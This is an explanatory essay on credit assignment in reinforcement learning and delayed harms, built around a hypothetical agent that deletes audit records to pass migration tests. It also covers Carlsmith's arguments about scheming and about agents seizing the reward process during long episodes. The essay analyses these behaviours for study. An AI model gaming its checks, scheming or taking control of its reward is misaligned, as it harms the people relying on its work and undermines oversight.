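# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning and the problem of delayed harms

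## Delayed consequences and the credit assignment problem

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result. It is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a score, and it gets harder as the gap between action and result grows. Researchers call it temporal credit assignment when the actions are spread over time. Societies have similar difficulty with harms that appear long after the decisions that caused them. Anyone who trains an AI system to work unattended for hours can face both problems, because the training signal comes late, the system may learn the wrong thing from it, and the resulting harm may not appear until the system has been in use for months.

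### The basic terms

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent observes some part of the environment and takes an action. The action changes the environment, and the agent may then receive a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward.

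An agent might be trained to move a company's database to a new system. Its actions are commands, such as copying a table, renaming a column or running the tests. One complete attempt at the job is an episode, and the record of what the agent observed and did during it is a trajectory. The trainer adds up the reward after the episode ends, and later events don't change the total. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which actions and their consequences count.

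The sum of the rewards in an episode is the return. Usually later rewards weigh less, so that an agent which receives r₁ after its first action, r₂ after its second and so on has the return

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

up to the last step of the episode. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, and it multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes three steps later than the first one adds only about 0.73. If γ is 0, as Barto explained in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (1995), only the immediate reward counts; as γ approaches 1, delay makes less and less difference.

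A value function predicts the return. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect on average from there if it follows its current policy. The value of an action is the return it can expect on average if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. If the action's value is higher than the situation's, the action is better than what the agent does there on average, and a learning algorithm can make it more likely. These estimates rely on limited feedback, because a reward indicates how well things went but not what the agent should have done instead.

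### Minsky's question

Minsky (1961) named the problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of the field. A game of chess or checkers ends in a clear win or loss, but the result depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

One could divide the credit evenly, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky allowed that this works when the decisions are independent enough of one another, but added that machines of that sort are correspondingly weak at solving problems. He cited a program by R. M. Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs for a simple simulated computer, ran them, and after each success made the individual instructions more likely to reappear. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance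 would have. Minsky thought this was because Friedberg's scheme credited instructions one by one, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together. Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field, doubted that "win, lose or draw" carries enough information for a machine to learn from in any reasonable time, and Minsky agreed.

Minsky's problem can involve decisions at different levels of a hierarchy as well as decisions spread over time. *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton's (1984) doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, addressed the temporal part. Barto, who supervised the thesis, later explained that the difficulty arises because actions have delayed consequences and the feedback at any moment generally reflects everything the agent has done so far. He noted that there would be little to solve if the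 agent faced a series of separate trials, each with one action and feedback on that action alone.

An early test of the ideas in Sutton's thesis was balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the learner received a signal only on failure, when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. Sutton added a critic, a second component that learns to predict future reward and uses those predictions to give the acting component immediate feedback. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) generalized this into a family of methods that learn from the change between successive predictions.

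### Why credit is hard to assign

Sixty years after Minsky, the field still had no agreed definition of credit. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the influence of an action over an outcome, which the agent has to estimate from finite experience. This definition is stricter than crediting every action in a successful run. The survey describes a small task in which the first move alone determines the result. An agent that makes the right first move wins whatever it does next, so every later action in the winning run is "optimal" even though none of them affects the outcome.

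"A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning" traces the difficulties to three properties of a task. One is depth, the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. In some tasks, the action leads to a reward only through further actions. For example, an agent that picks up a key must still walk to the door and open it. In other tasks, the outcome is already settled but arrives late, so the decisions in between hardly matter. Psychologists had already studied this second case in animals, as delayed reinforcement. The learner then has to ignore a long run of irrelevant decisions. Most algorithms do this poorly because they treat closeness in time as a sign of responsibility, and so reinforce whatever the agent happened to be doing just before the reward.

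Another difficulty is that a single action may have little influence on the outcome, either because the environment is so random that no action shifts the odds by much or because success requires one specific sequence of actions out of a huge number. This influence can be measured by how far the probability distribution of the return given the situation and the action departs from the distribution given the situation alone. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations and actions the agent meets. If no policy can bring that average above some small number ε, the task is "ε-information sparse", which means that knowing the agent's action barely helps predict the return.

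Pignatelli and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse sparse rewards with delayed ones, which is easy to do because a single reward at the end of a long episode looks like both. If pulling a lever always produces a reward a hundred steps later, the reward is delayed but reliable. A combination lock that opens immediately, but only for one setting in a million, gives a sparse reward with no delay. A better method for assigning credit to earlier actions would help an agent with the lever but not with the lock, where it has hardly any successes to learn from.

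The remaining property is breadth, which means that many different histories may lead to the same result, with no bottleneck decision that the agent has to get right. Breadth makes it easier for the agent to succeed but harder to determine the value of each action. Common algorithms stop exploring once they have found a few good routes, so they never properly evaluate the others. This makes it harder to judge whether one action is better than another, because the comparison depends on good estimates of both.

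Exploration also complicates credit assignment. An agent has to find the key and the door by chance at least once before any method can credit the key, and researchers find it hard to tell whether an agent failed because it never had a success or because it had one and learned the wrong thing from it. According to the survey, it is an open question how many successes a method needs before it starts to converge on a good policy.

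The problem is messier outside machine learning. The damage from a company's or government's decision can appear years later, spread in small amounts across many people and mixed with the effects of other causes. Disease from asbestos, for example, can appear decades after exposure. One factory's contribution to a city's air pollution may be too small to detect in any one patient, which is another case of weak influence. By the time the pattern is visible, the people who made the decision have often left their positions. A trainer can run the same task ten thousand times, vary one decision, and keep a complete trajectory of each run, which a society cannot do. However, people can reason from chemistry or a similar case elsewhere and act before the harm occurs, whereas an algorithm that learns only from returns has to wait for the reward.

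### Long tasks, long contexts, long memories

Many current agents consist of a language model inside a software loop that executes its commands. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that researchers routinely conflate three of the senses in which people call such agents "long". A long-horizon task requires many decisions in sequence. A long context window is a property of the model and lets it attend to a large amount of text at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system and keeps information from one step or session available at a later one.

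Any of these can occur without the others. A model with a short context can work through a very long task if the surrounding software summarises the earlier steps, though a summary may omit a detail that matters. An assistant that stores its user's preferences has long-term memory but may never be given a long task.

Neither memory nor context moves the point at which the reward stops. An agent might keep a flawless note of everything it did to the database, and still have the note six months later. If the trainer closed the count after eight hours, nothing that happens in month six changes the policy through that episode's return. What does change with the length of the task is the quality of the signal. Across the literature, Chen and colleagues see single end-of-task rewards and pass-or-fail checks growing less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers responding with denser signals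 for individual steps. (A single annotator sorted the papers, largely by rule, so this is evidence about where the field sees the trouble, and it puts no number on the loss.)

### A wrong goal, a lack of skill, a bad reward

Suppose a trained agent deletes files it should have kept. This is a failure of skill if the agent was trying to do what its designers intended but made a mistake, such as taking the files for temporary ones. It is a goal error if the agent was competently pursuing something its designers did not intend. A misspecified reward is a fault in the scoring rule, which gives high scores to behaviour the designers would reject. This fault exists before any agent trains on the rule.

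A formal definition of a goal helps separate misspecified rewards, goal errors and failures of skill. Pignatelli and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and they distinguish the designer's ranking from the agent's own. They do not use this distinction to classify faults, but it works well for that. The reward is misspecified when it fails to match the designer's ranking. The agent has a goal error when it competently pursues a ranking that differs from the designer's. A failure of skill can occur even when the reward and the agent's ranking both match the designer's.

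The bad reward and the wrong goal can also occur separately. An agent trained on a faulty reward may still behave well if it never came across the behaviour that the reward values too highly. Even with a faultless reward, an agent may learn the wrong goal if that goal and the right one required the same actions in every training episode. More practice should fix a lack of skill, but it may well make a goal error worse, since the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong thing.

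### The database migration

In a version of the migration with invented numbers, the job takes 400 steps over 8 hours. The only reward comes at the end, when the trainer runs a set of tests and gives 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail (an outcome reward). The discount factor γ is 1, so delay does not reduce a reward's value. At step 40 the agent can delete a batch of old audit records. If it does, the tests always pass. If it takes the careful route and keeps them, the tests pass 90% of the time. On day 180 an auditor asks for the records in one case out of five. If they are gone, the company loses 5 units, where passing the tests is worth 1.

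| Route | Average reward at hour 8 | Average loss on day 180 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the records | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Keep the records | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Inside the episode, deletion is better by 0.1. Over the half-year it is worse by 0.9.

The usual difficulties of credit assignment all arise within the eight hours. The deletion comes 360 steps before the reward, it raises the chance of a pass by only ten percentage points, and many sequences of commands end in a pass. A weak algorithm might therefore miss the shortcut, which would be better for the company. An excellent one would identify the deletion at step 40 as the decision that mattered and make it more likely, which would be correct given the return it received.

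The audit is therefore a different problem from the delay that Minsky and Sutton had in mind. Day 180 is 540 episode-lengths after the start of the job, and the loss never enters any return, so an algorithm has no loss to assign to step 40. The deletion itself is on the trajectory, so the designer could still correct the reward by adding a penalty of 1 for deleting the records, which would reproduce the true balance exactly. To do this, the designer would have to anticipate the audit.

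The reward in this example is plainly misspecified. It is harder to tell whether the agent also has a goal error, because an agent that thought the records were junk would leave the same command in the log as one that had learned to get the tests to pass by any means.

Training on longer tasks might expose or hide an error like this one. If an episode ran past day 180, the return would include the loss, and the agent would no longer gain by deleting. A month-long episode would end five months before the audit and surround step 40 with thousands of other steps, and the trainer would have fewer such episodes to learn from.

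## Setting how far back the training signal reaches

An algorithm can attribute a loss to the deletion at step 40 only if the trainer counts that loss. The trainer controls what counts by setting the discount factor and choosing where the episode ends.

### Discounting

Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives n steps after an action by γⁿ. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and about 37% at γ = 0.999.

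In the migration example, suppose the trainer holds the episode open until the audit on day 180 and the agent keeps working around the clock at its usual 50 steps an hour. The audit then happens about 216,000 steps after the start of the job and about 215,600 steps after the tests.

| γ | Steps until a reward's weight halves | Weight left after 1,000 steps | Weight of the audit relative to the tests |
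|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.004% | about 10⁻⁹⁴¹ |
| 0.999 | 693 | 37% | about 10⁻⁹⁴ |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 90% | less than a billionth |
| 0.99999 | 69,314 | 99% | 12% |

On average, deleting the records gains 0.1 at the tests and loses 1.0 at the audit. The audit therefore changes which route is better only if its discounted weight is more than a tenth of the tests' weight. This requires γ²¹⁵⁶⁰⁰ > 0.1, or a γ above about 0.99999. At 0.9999, the return still includes the loss, but discounting makes it far too small to change which route is better.

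However, γ applies per step, and a step can last any length of time. If the agent stops work at hour 8 and the trainer waits, the audit could be step 401, and even a γ of 0.99 would leave it almost at full weight. No one can work out from γ how many days ahead training reaches unless they also know what counts as a step.

Some recent methods for training language-model agents leave discounting out. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) train for the undiscounted probability of success. *TAPO* (2026) describes a success-or-failure signal at the end of the episode as typical of agent tasks. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same set-up to tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, and rewards only the last token of the whole trajectory. For agents like these, the reach of the training signal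 depends on where the episode ends.

### Where the episode ends

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this limit in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. He imagines training on episodes that last a calendar month. The updates to the agent's policy depend only on what an action led to over the following month, and they penalise the agent for ignoring those consequences. Carlsmith argues that training on month-long episodes, like training on five-minute ones, puts no direct pressure on the agent to care about what happens after the episode ends, and penalises it for openly giving up reward within the episode for the sake of something later.

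So eight-hour migrations don't teach an agent to harm the company on day 180. They leave its attitude to day 180 to other influences, such as the text the model learned from beforehand. (It may still acquire a goal that extends past the episode, but not because anyone rewarded it for later events.)

Trainers usually pick some natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and call that the episode. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith warns that this unit may differ from the "incentivized episode", the period that training actually pushes the agent to consider. The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run. If training lasts from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on consequences more than six months after an action. An audit 180 days after the agent deletes records would fall within that run only if the agent deleted them in the first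 day or two.

The incentivized episode can also be longer than the trainer intends. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which each day is an episode, and the agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when a higher reward follows it, learned to take the 1. But with certain settings, Q-learning learned to give away the 10 almost 90% of the time, even though it ignored rewards in later episodes. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value. An agent that usually gives also tends to start its day with a gift from the day before, and the algorithm counts that gift toward the value of giving.

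Something similar could happen in the migration if the trainer reused one database from episode to episode, since records deleted on Monday would still be missing on Tuesday. Restoring the database between episodes would prevent this, but it would also erase any damage before anyone could notice it.

### What a longer episode would catch

If the episode includes the audit and rewards aren't discounted, the shortcut scores 0.9 lower than keeping the records instead of 0.1 higher, so training favours keeping them. The designer would only have to include the company's losses in the reward and let the episode run until the audit. They wouldn't have to write a rule against deletion or even think of it.

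One argument for longer episodes is that they give a wrong goal more chances to lower the agent's reward, which could reduce goal errors. An agent trying to "get the tests to pass" may earn almost the same reward up to hour 8 as one trying to "move the data intact", but their results differ on day 180. Carlsmith makes a related point that a supervisor judging an agent early may be able to see that its behaviour will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will also cause "harmful externalities". A reward given after three years could depend on those too.

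With these invented numbers, the audit is easier to learn from than the tests, provided training can wait for its result. After a deletion, the return is 1 four times out of five and −4 otherwise. The routes' average returns differ by 0.9, and that difference reaches twice its standard error after about 20 attempts on each route. The shortcut's 0.1 advantage at hour 8 takes about 36 attempts on each route to reach the same threshold.

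Waiting is the obvious difficulty. A trainer could run forty migrations side by side and get all the audit results in the same half-year. But reinforcement learning works in rounds: the agent tries something, the algorithm changes the policy, and the agent has to try again with the new policy. A hundred rounds of eight hours take 33 days. A hundred rounds of 180 days take 49 years, and more computers won't shorten them. Carlsmith considers training an agent on year-long attempts to maximise a company's profit and dismisses it because "there isn't enough time". (A trainer can reward forecasts of later results instead, which brings problems of its own.)

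A simulation can skip ahead in time. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training tasks for them, and they describe environments that replicate ordinary software such as spreadsheets and booking sites. In such an environment, a simulated auditor could turn up one minute after the migration finishes. However, someone would have to think of the auditor and build it, whereas a longer episode was attractive because nobody had to anticipate the harm.

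Some consequences never enter the return, however long the episode lasts. Suppose the migration makes every search a little slower, and staff lose a few minutes a week. If nobody records the lost time, the return won't include it after 180 days or ten years. Or suppose a former customer loses money because they need one of the deleted records to prove a payment. A reward based only on the company's losses leaves that out. The trainer could decide to count customers' losses too, but that decision is about whose losses matter, not how long the episode should be.

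I think the case for longer episodes is sound but incomplete, because Carlsmith also gives reasons why they could make things worse. An agent that cares only about its reward within the episode has more opportunity to scheme if the episode lasts a month rather than five minutes. For example, it would have an incentive to help take control of the reward process if doing so would increase its reward before the month ended. He also thinks longer episodes make goals that extend past the episode at least somewhat more likely, because the agent gets more practice thinking about distant consequences. He calls part of this argument especially speculative.

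### How little a long attempt reveals

The survey by Chen and colleagues found that pass-or-fail checks become less informative as tasks get longer, but it did not measure by how much. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a rough estimate in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compared reinforcement learning with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text.

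Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token. It learns less as it gets better at predicting the next token, and Ord puts the amount at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single right-or-wrong signal, so it learns less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens.

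For long agent tasks, his figure is less than 1 bit per million tokens. He based this on software tasks that take people about an hour and a half and that OpenAI's o3 model completed half the time. He guessed that each attempt used a million tokens, since he knew only that the testers had allowed about 16 million in total, including the tokens the model read.

A pass-or-fail result can't carry more than one bit, and it usually carries less. If the agent passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

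H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Each attempt yields 1 bit of information when the probability of passing, p, is 0.5. The yield falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because a predictable result provides no information. An agent that always takes the careful route in the migration passes 90% of the time, so each attempt yields 0.47 bits. An agent that always deletes the records always passes, so its attempts yield nothing. Once the agent has settled on deleting the records, the test results provide no further training signal to change that behavior.

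Developers choose tasks with the pass rate in mind, because common algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task and learn nothing when every attempt gets the same score. Wasting a task is expensive, since Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing costs per task. Several of their interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, an attempt yields about 0.14 bits of information. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reached around 70%.

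Ord's numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Partial marks can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He adds that bits differ in value, since whether the agent succeeded is nearly always worth knowing and the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is not. He also acknowledges that reinforcement learning has clearly worked in mathematics and software engineering. His best guess is that the shortage of information limits breadth, so models improve greatly at what developers train them on and less at everything else.

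That guess matters for goal errors, if it is right, because a late harm is often something the training task didn't cover. A longer episode doesn't remove the shortage, but it can change what the few bits are about. At hour 8, an agent that always deletes learns nothing from its results. On day 180 it learns 0.72 bits per attempt, since one attempt in five ends in a loss. The amount of activity behind those bits would be enormous if the agent worked throughout. By the conversion in Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a screenshot record of eight months of computer use takes about 10 billion tokens, so 180 days would take about 7 billion. (Most of these would be tokens the agent reads, whereas Ord counted the ones it writes.)

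### Effective horizon length

Forecasters had tried to put a price on long horizons before anyone was training language-model agents on a large scale. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI system, one with a very large effect on the world. For the group of scenarios she took most seriously, she used the formula

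training computation = F × H × KP^α.

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", roughly a second of work at human speed. KP^α is the number of samples the model needs, which grows with its parameter count, P. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of activity needed to get one sample's worth of feedback.

In this formula, doubling H doubles the compute needed for training. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several years was plausible. Her median estimate ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on H.

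She distinguished H from the length of the task. A customer-service call lasts a few minutes, but much of what a model must learn to handle one is how to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with every token. She thought a long horizon might still be necessary for abilities that evolution had shaped over many generations, each lasting years. She also noted that training with a long horizon would take too long unless models ran far faster than human speed.

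Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested how the cost of training depends on the horizon. They used a deliberately simple task in which the agent labels one handwritten digit per step and immediately gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The digits are independent, so a label has no effect on any later reward. The researchers then made the algorithm credit each action with later rewards anyway, over a horizon of h steps, by setting

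γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1).

At h = 1, γ is 0 and each label gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, the longest horizon they tried, γ is about 0.992 and each label also gets credit for hundreds of rewards it had nothing to do with. (By the same formula, a horizon of 216,000 steps, enough to reach the audit, needs a γ of about 0.99999.)

The irrelevant rewards make the updates noisier. In theory, the variance of the updates is approximately Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2), where h is the horizon, Σ is noise from the task itself and Π is noise from misplaced credit. The second term is zero at h = 1 and grows almost in proportion to h for large h. A trainer can offset extra variance with proportionally more data, so the data needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. When Hilton and colleagues counted the steps needed to reach 99% accuracy, the results followed this pattern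 closely, though less well at short horizons and for larger models.

This means long horizons need less training than multiplying by H would suggest. Doubling the horizon doubles the training needed only when the fixed part is negligible, and Hilton and colleagues weren't sure that this is true of any realistic task. But their experiment had no delayed consequences and no need to explore, so it measured only the extra training needed to look further ahead when there is nothing there to find. Cotra's H was meant to cover sparse and noisy rewards as well. Hilton and colleagues also found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on the digits at h = 1. They thought a longer horizon could plausibly explain some of that gap, but they didn't vary the horizon in Dota 2 to check.

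*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later review by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concluded that the idea couldn't support numerical forecasts. Horizon length is hard to measure, and developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. Language models, for example, get most of their training from predicting one token at a time. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) predicted the results of training runs with up to 100 times more computation in two games. This helps a developer who is scaling up training in a known environment, but it doesn't show how much more training a longer horizon requires in general.

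Training mostly on short tasks is an efficient way to teach skills. An agent can learn to copy tables and rename columns in exercises that last only minutes. But those exercises contain no audits, so they don't reward the agent for keeping the records an audit would check.

### Are long horizons harder in principle?

There is a theoretical argument that length itself adds little difficulty. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of episodes an agent needs grows at least in proportion to the horizon, even if the total reward per episode never exceeds 1. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), showing that the number needs to grow only with a power of the logarithm of the horizon. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives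 that power as the cube. Going from 400 steps to 216,000 would then multiply the limit on the number of episodes by about 9, compared with 540 under proportional growth.

The cap on total reward makes the comparison fair. Without it, longer episodes would offer more total reward, and an error of a given size would not mean the same thing in a long episode as in a short one. A single pass-or-fail reward at the end satisfies the cap automatically.

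The proof works by reusing experience. Wang and colleagues first construct a finite set of policies that is sure to contain a nearly optimal one. Because testing each policy separately would take far too many episodes, their algorithm records what happened each time the agent took a given action in a given situation, then combines these records into simulated episodes for policies it hasn't tried. It returns to the real environment only when it has too few records to simulate them reliably.

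This result answers the claim that long horizons are hopeless, but it doesn't help much with the migration. It applies to environments with a limited number of situations, and the number of episodes in the proof grows with the fifth power of the number of situations and the fourth power of the number of actions. For a language-model agent, the situation includes everything it has read and written, so the number of possible situations is astronomical and grows with every step. The theorem also covers only the number of episodes, so even if the agent needed no more of them than before, each one would still take 180 days.

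### Episode lengths in 2026

Published training methods use episodes lasting minutes or hours. Zhang and colleagues limited episodes to between 10 and 50 turns, where a turn is one exchange between the agent and its environment. On a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the success rate rose with the limit up to a point and then levelled off, while the computation required kept rising in proportion to episode length. They also cite earlier work in which training with a large limit from the start collapsed or led agents to waste steps.

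Their solution is to adjust the limit during training, moving it gradually towards the length that 90% of successful attempts stay within, plus a small margin. This reduced the tokens used per training step by up to 25% and gave the best success rates in their comparison. It also ties episode length to how long the agent takes to succeed, which may be unrelated to how long the consequences take to appear. In the migration, a method like this would settle near 400 steps, because that is when the tests pass.

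In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with much longer episodes, training an agent to reproduce machine-learning research papers, which can take more than 12 hours each. They considered reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible, so they stopped attempts after 2 hours, then 4, then 6 as training progressed, and had another model score whatever the agent had produced. The average score on PaperBench, a benchmark for this task, rose from 55.92 before this training to 57.29, 58.65 and 62.59 with the 2-, 4- and 6-hour limits. The later stages also had more training behind them, so the longer limits may not account for all of the improvement. Even the 6-hour limit was shorter than a typical full attempt, since the agent averaged 8.9 hours per paper in tests before the reinforcement learning began.

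Longer episodes don't always contain more useful work. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), a configuration error caused 98.3% of the agent's attempts to summarise its full history to fail. The agent forgot what it had finished and repeated it, and the average episode grew from 22 turns to 30. The run kept producing rewards, so the trainers had to look at what the agent remembered to find the cause.

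Long episodes can be inefficient for the hardware too. *WAR* (2026) describes systems that can't start the next round of training until every attempt has finished, so a few slow attempts leave many machines idle. Long episodes can also make it unclear what counts as a single attempt. *QwenGyre* (2026) examines a job that took 636 requests to the model to build a set of Python packages from a written specification. The main agent handed parts of the job to helper agents and condensed its history, and the record split into ten candidate trajectories for training.

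## Assigning credit among the steps of an episode

Suppose the trainer does wait for the audit and then gives the agent a single reward for the whole job: 1 if all goes well, 0 if the tests fail, and −4 if an auditor asks for deleted records. If the agent currently deletes the records half the time, its expected reward on reaching step 40 is 0.45, midway between the averages of 0 for deleting them and 0.9 for keeping them. The penalty now affects training, but an algorithm still has to attribute it to step 40 rather than to the other 399 steps.

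### Crediting every step with the final return

The simplest procedure waits for the end of the attempt and credits every action with the whole return. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo method. A policy-gradient algorithm of this kind changes the policy in proportion to

Σₜ (G − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes that action more likely. G is the return and b is a baseline, usually the average return. After a better-than-average attempt, every action in it becomes more likely. After a worse one, every action becomes less likely.

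The algorithm needs neither predictions nor a complete view of the environment. Its updates are correct on average but noisy. Four in five deletions go unpunished because no auditor asks, and the agent gets full credit for them.

The gap between the two routes reaches twice its standard error after about 20 attempts on each, which would be enough if step 40 were the only step in question. But if each of the other 399 steps also offers two options that make no difference, about 18 of those choices will reach the same threshold by chance. The method would therefore flag these choices along with the deletion, and only more attempts could rule them out.

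### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that Sutton set out in 1988, updates each prediction as soon as the next one is available. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm computes the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the predicted return from s. It then moves V(s) by a fraction α of that error, and α is called the learning rate.

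Once the predictions are accurate, this is what the trainer needs. The prediction is 0.45 before step 40 and falls to 0 if the agent deletes the records, so the error at that step is −0.45. If the agent keeps them, the error is +0.45. Whether an auditor asks for them doesn't change the error at step 40, because it produces a separate error at the end of the episode.

Accurate predictions take a long time to learn, though. If they all start at 0, the first attempt changes only the prediction for the last step, and the second also changes the prediction for the step before it. In a simple chain of 400 steps, the prediction at step 40 first changes on attempt 361. With a learning rate of 0.1, it gets halfway to the right value after about 3,600 attempts.

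Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates can grow exponentially with the delay. In the simple chain, it grows only in proportion to the delay. They also proved that a delayed reward can disturb the Monte Carlo estimates of exponentially many situations.

Eligibility traces shorten the wait by letting each new error update all recent situations at once. The algorithm keeps a trace for each situation, raises it by 1 each time the agent visits, and multiplies it by γλ at every later step. Each update is proportional to the situation's trace. With λ at 0, this is the one-step method above, and with λ at 1, it comes close to crediting every step with the final return. At λ = 0.9, the value Arjona-Medina and colleagues used in their comparisons, a trace of 1 at step 40 shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ by step 400, compared with about 0.03 at λ = 0.99.

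The method also assumes that the current situation contains everything that matters for later rewards. An agent that summarises its history may have no mention of the deletion in its context by step 200. The prediction at step 200 is then the same average for both routes, and one-step learning passes it back to both.

### Moving the reward to the steps that predict it

RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed, treats the problem as prediction from complete records. A recurrent neural network reads finished attempts and learns to predict the final return at every step. The trainer then removes the reward from the end and pays it out along the way:

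new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1.

If the network has trained on enough attempts of both kinds, its prediction falls from 0.45 to 0 when the agent deletes the records, and the agent immediately receives a reward of −0.45. The network learns directly from final returns, so the information doesn't have to travel back one step at a time.

The redistributed rewards must add up to the original return in every attempt, so the algorithm corrects any prediction error at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the best policies under the old rewards are still the best under the new ones, even when the redistribution is poor. A good redistribution only makes learning faster. In the ideal case, no action changes the expected reward from later steps, so the algorithm can judge an action by the average reward that immediately follows it. At the other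 extreme, *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method that gives every step an equal share of the return, the even division that Minsky considered in 1961.

A network that reads the whole record can predict the outcome correctly without identifying the action that caused it. If a log entry at step 390 lists the missing tables, the network can predict the loss from that entry without using the command at step 40. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the changes from one step to the next instead of the full situation at each step, so that later inputs don't repeat the effects of earlier actions.

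"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" tests RUDDER on three artificial tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, a bomb goes off at the end of the episode. Visiting the bomb to defuse it gives a reward of 1,000 half the time, but each step towards it gives a small penalty and each step away a small reward. In another, moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 at the second step and 150 at the twentieth, while any other opening gives 50 immediately. RUDDER learned faster than every other method tested at every delay, and its lead grew as the delay got longer.

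The results on 52 Atari video games were more modest. RUDDER learned faster than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on 32 games and slower on 20. Its final score was higher than PPO's on 29 games and lower on 23. Its gains were large on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where the score arrives only at the end.

The RUDDER paper also warns that the network has trouble with very long sequences and that redistribution can create spurious rewards. Its Atari experiments split the gameplay records into chunks of 500 frames. A 400-step migration would fit into one chunk, but a command and its output are much harder to read than a frame of Bowling. RUDDER could in principle find the deletion if the trainer had enough attempts to teach the network what deleted records lead to.

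### Asking which actions the outcome makes likelier

Hindsight credit assignment works backwards from the result. Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced it in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019). It compares two probabilities of the same action in the same situation: the ordinary one, π(a | s), and the probability once the outcome z is known, h(a | s, z). Their ratio is 1 if the action had nothing to do with the outcome. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio below 1 means it made the outcome less likely. The value of an action is then

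q(s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s) × h(a | s, z)/π(a | s) × z,

where z runs over the possible returns. For the deletion at step 40, the numbers are as follows.

| Final reward | How often it occurs | Chance that the agent deleted the records | Ratio to the usual 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 47% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| −4 | 10% | 100% | 2 |

The sum is 0.85 × 0.94 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 × (−4), or 0, the correct value of deleting. A score of −4 shows for certain what the agent did at step 40, while a score of 1 is almost no evidence either way. The method can also use one attempt to update its estimates for actions the agent didn't take, because the same outcome changes the probability of each alternative.

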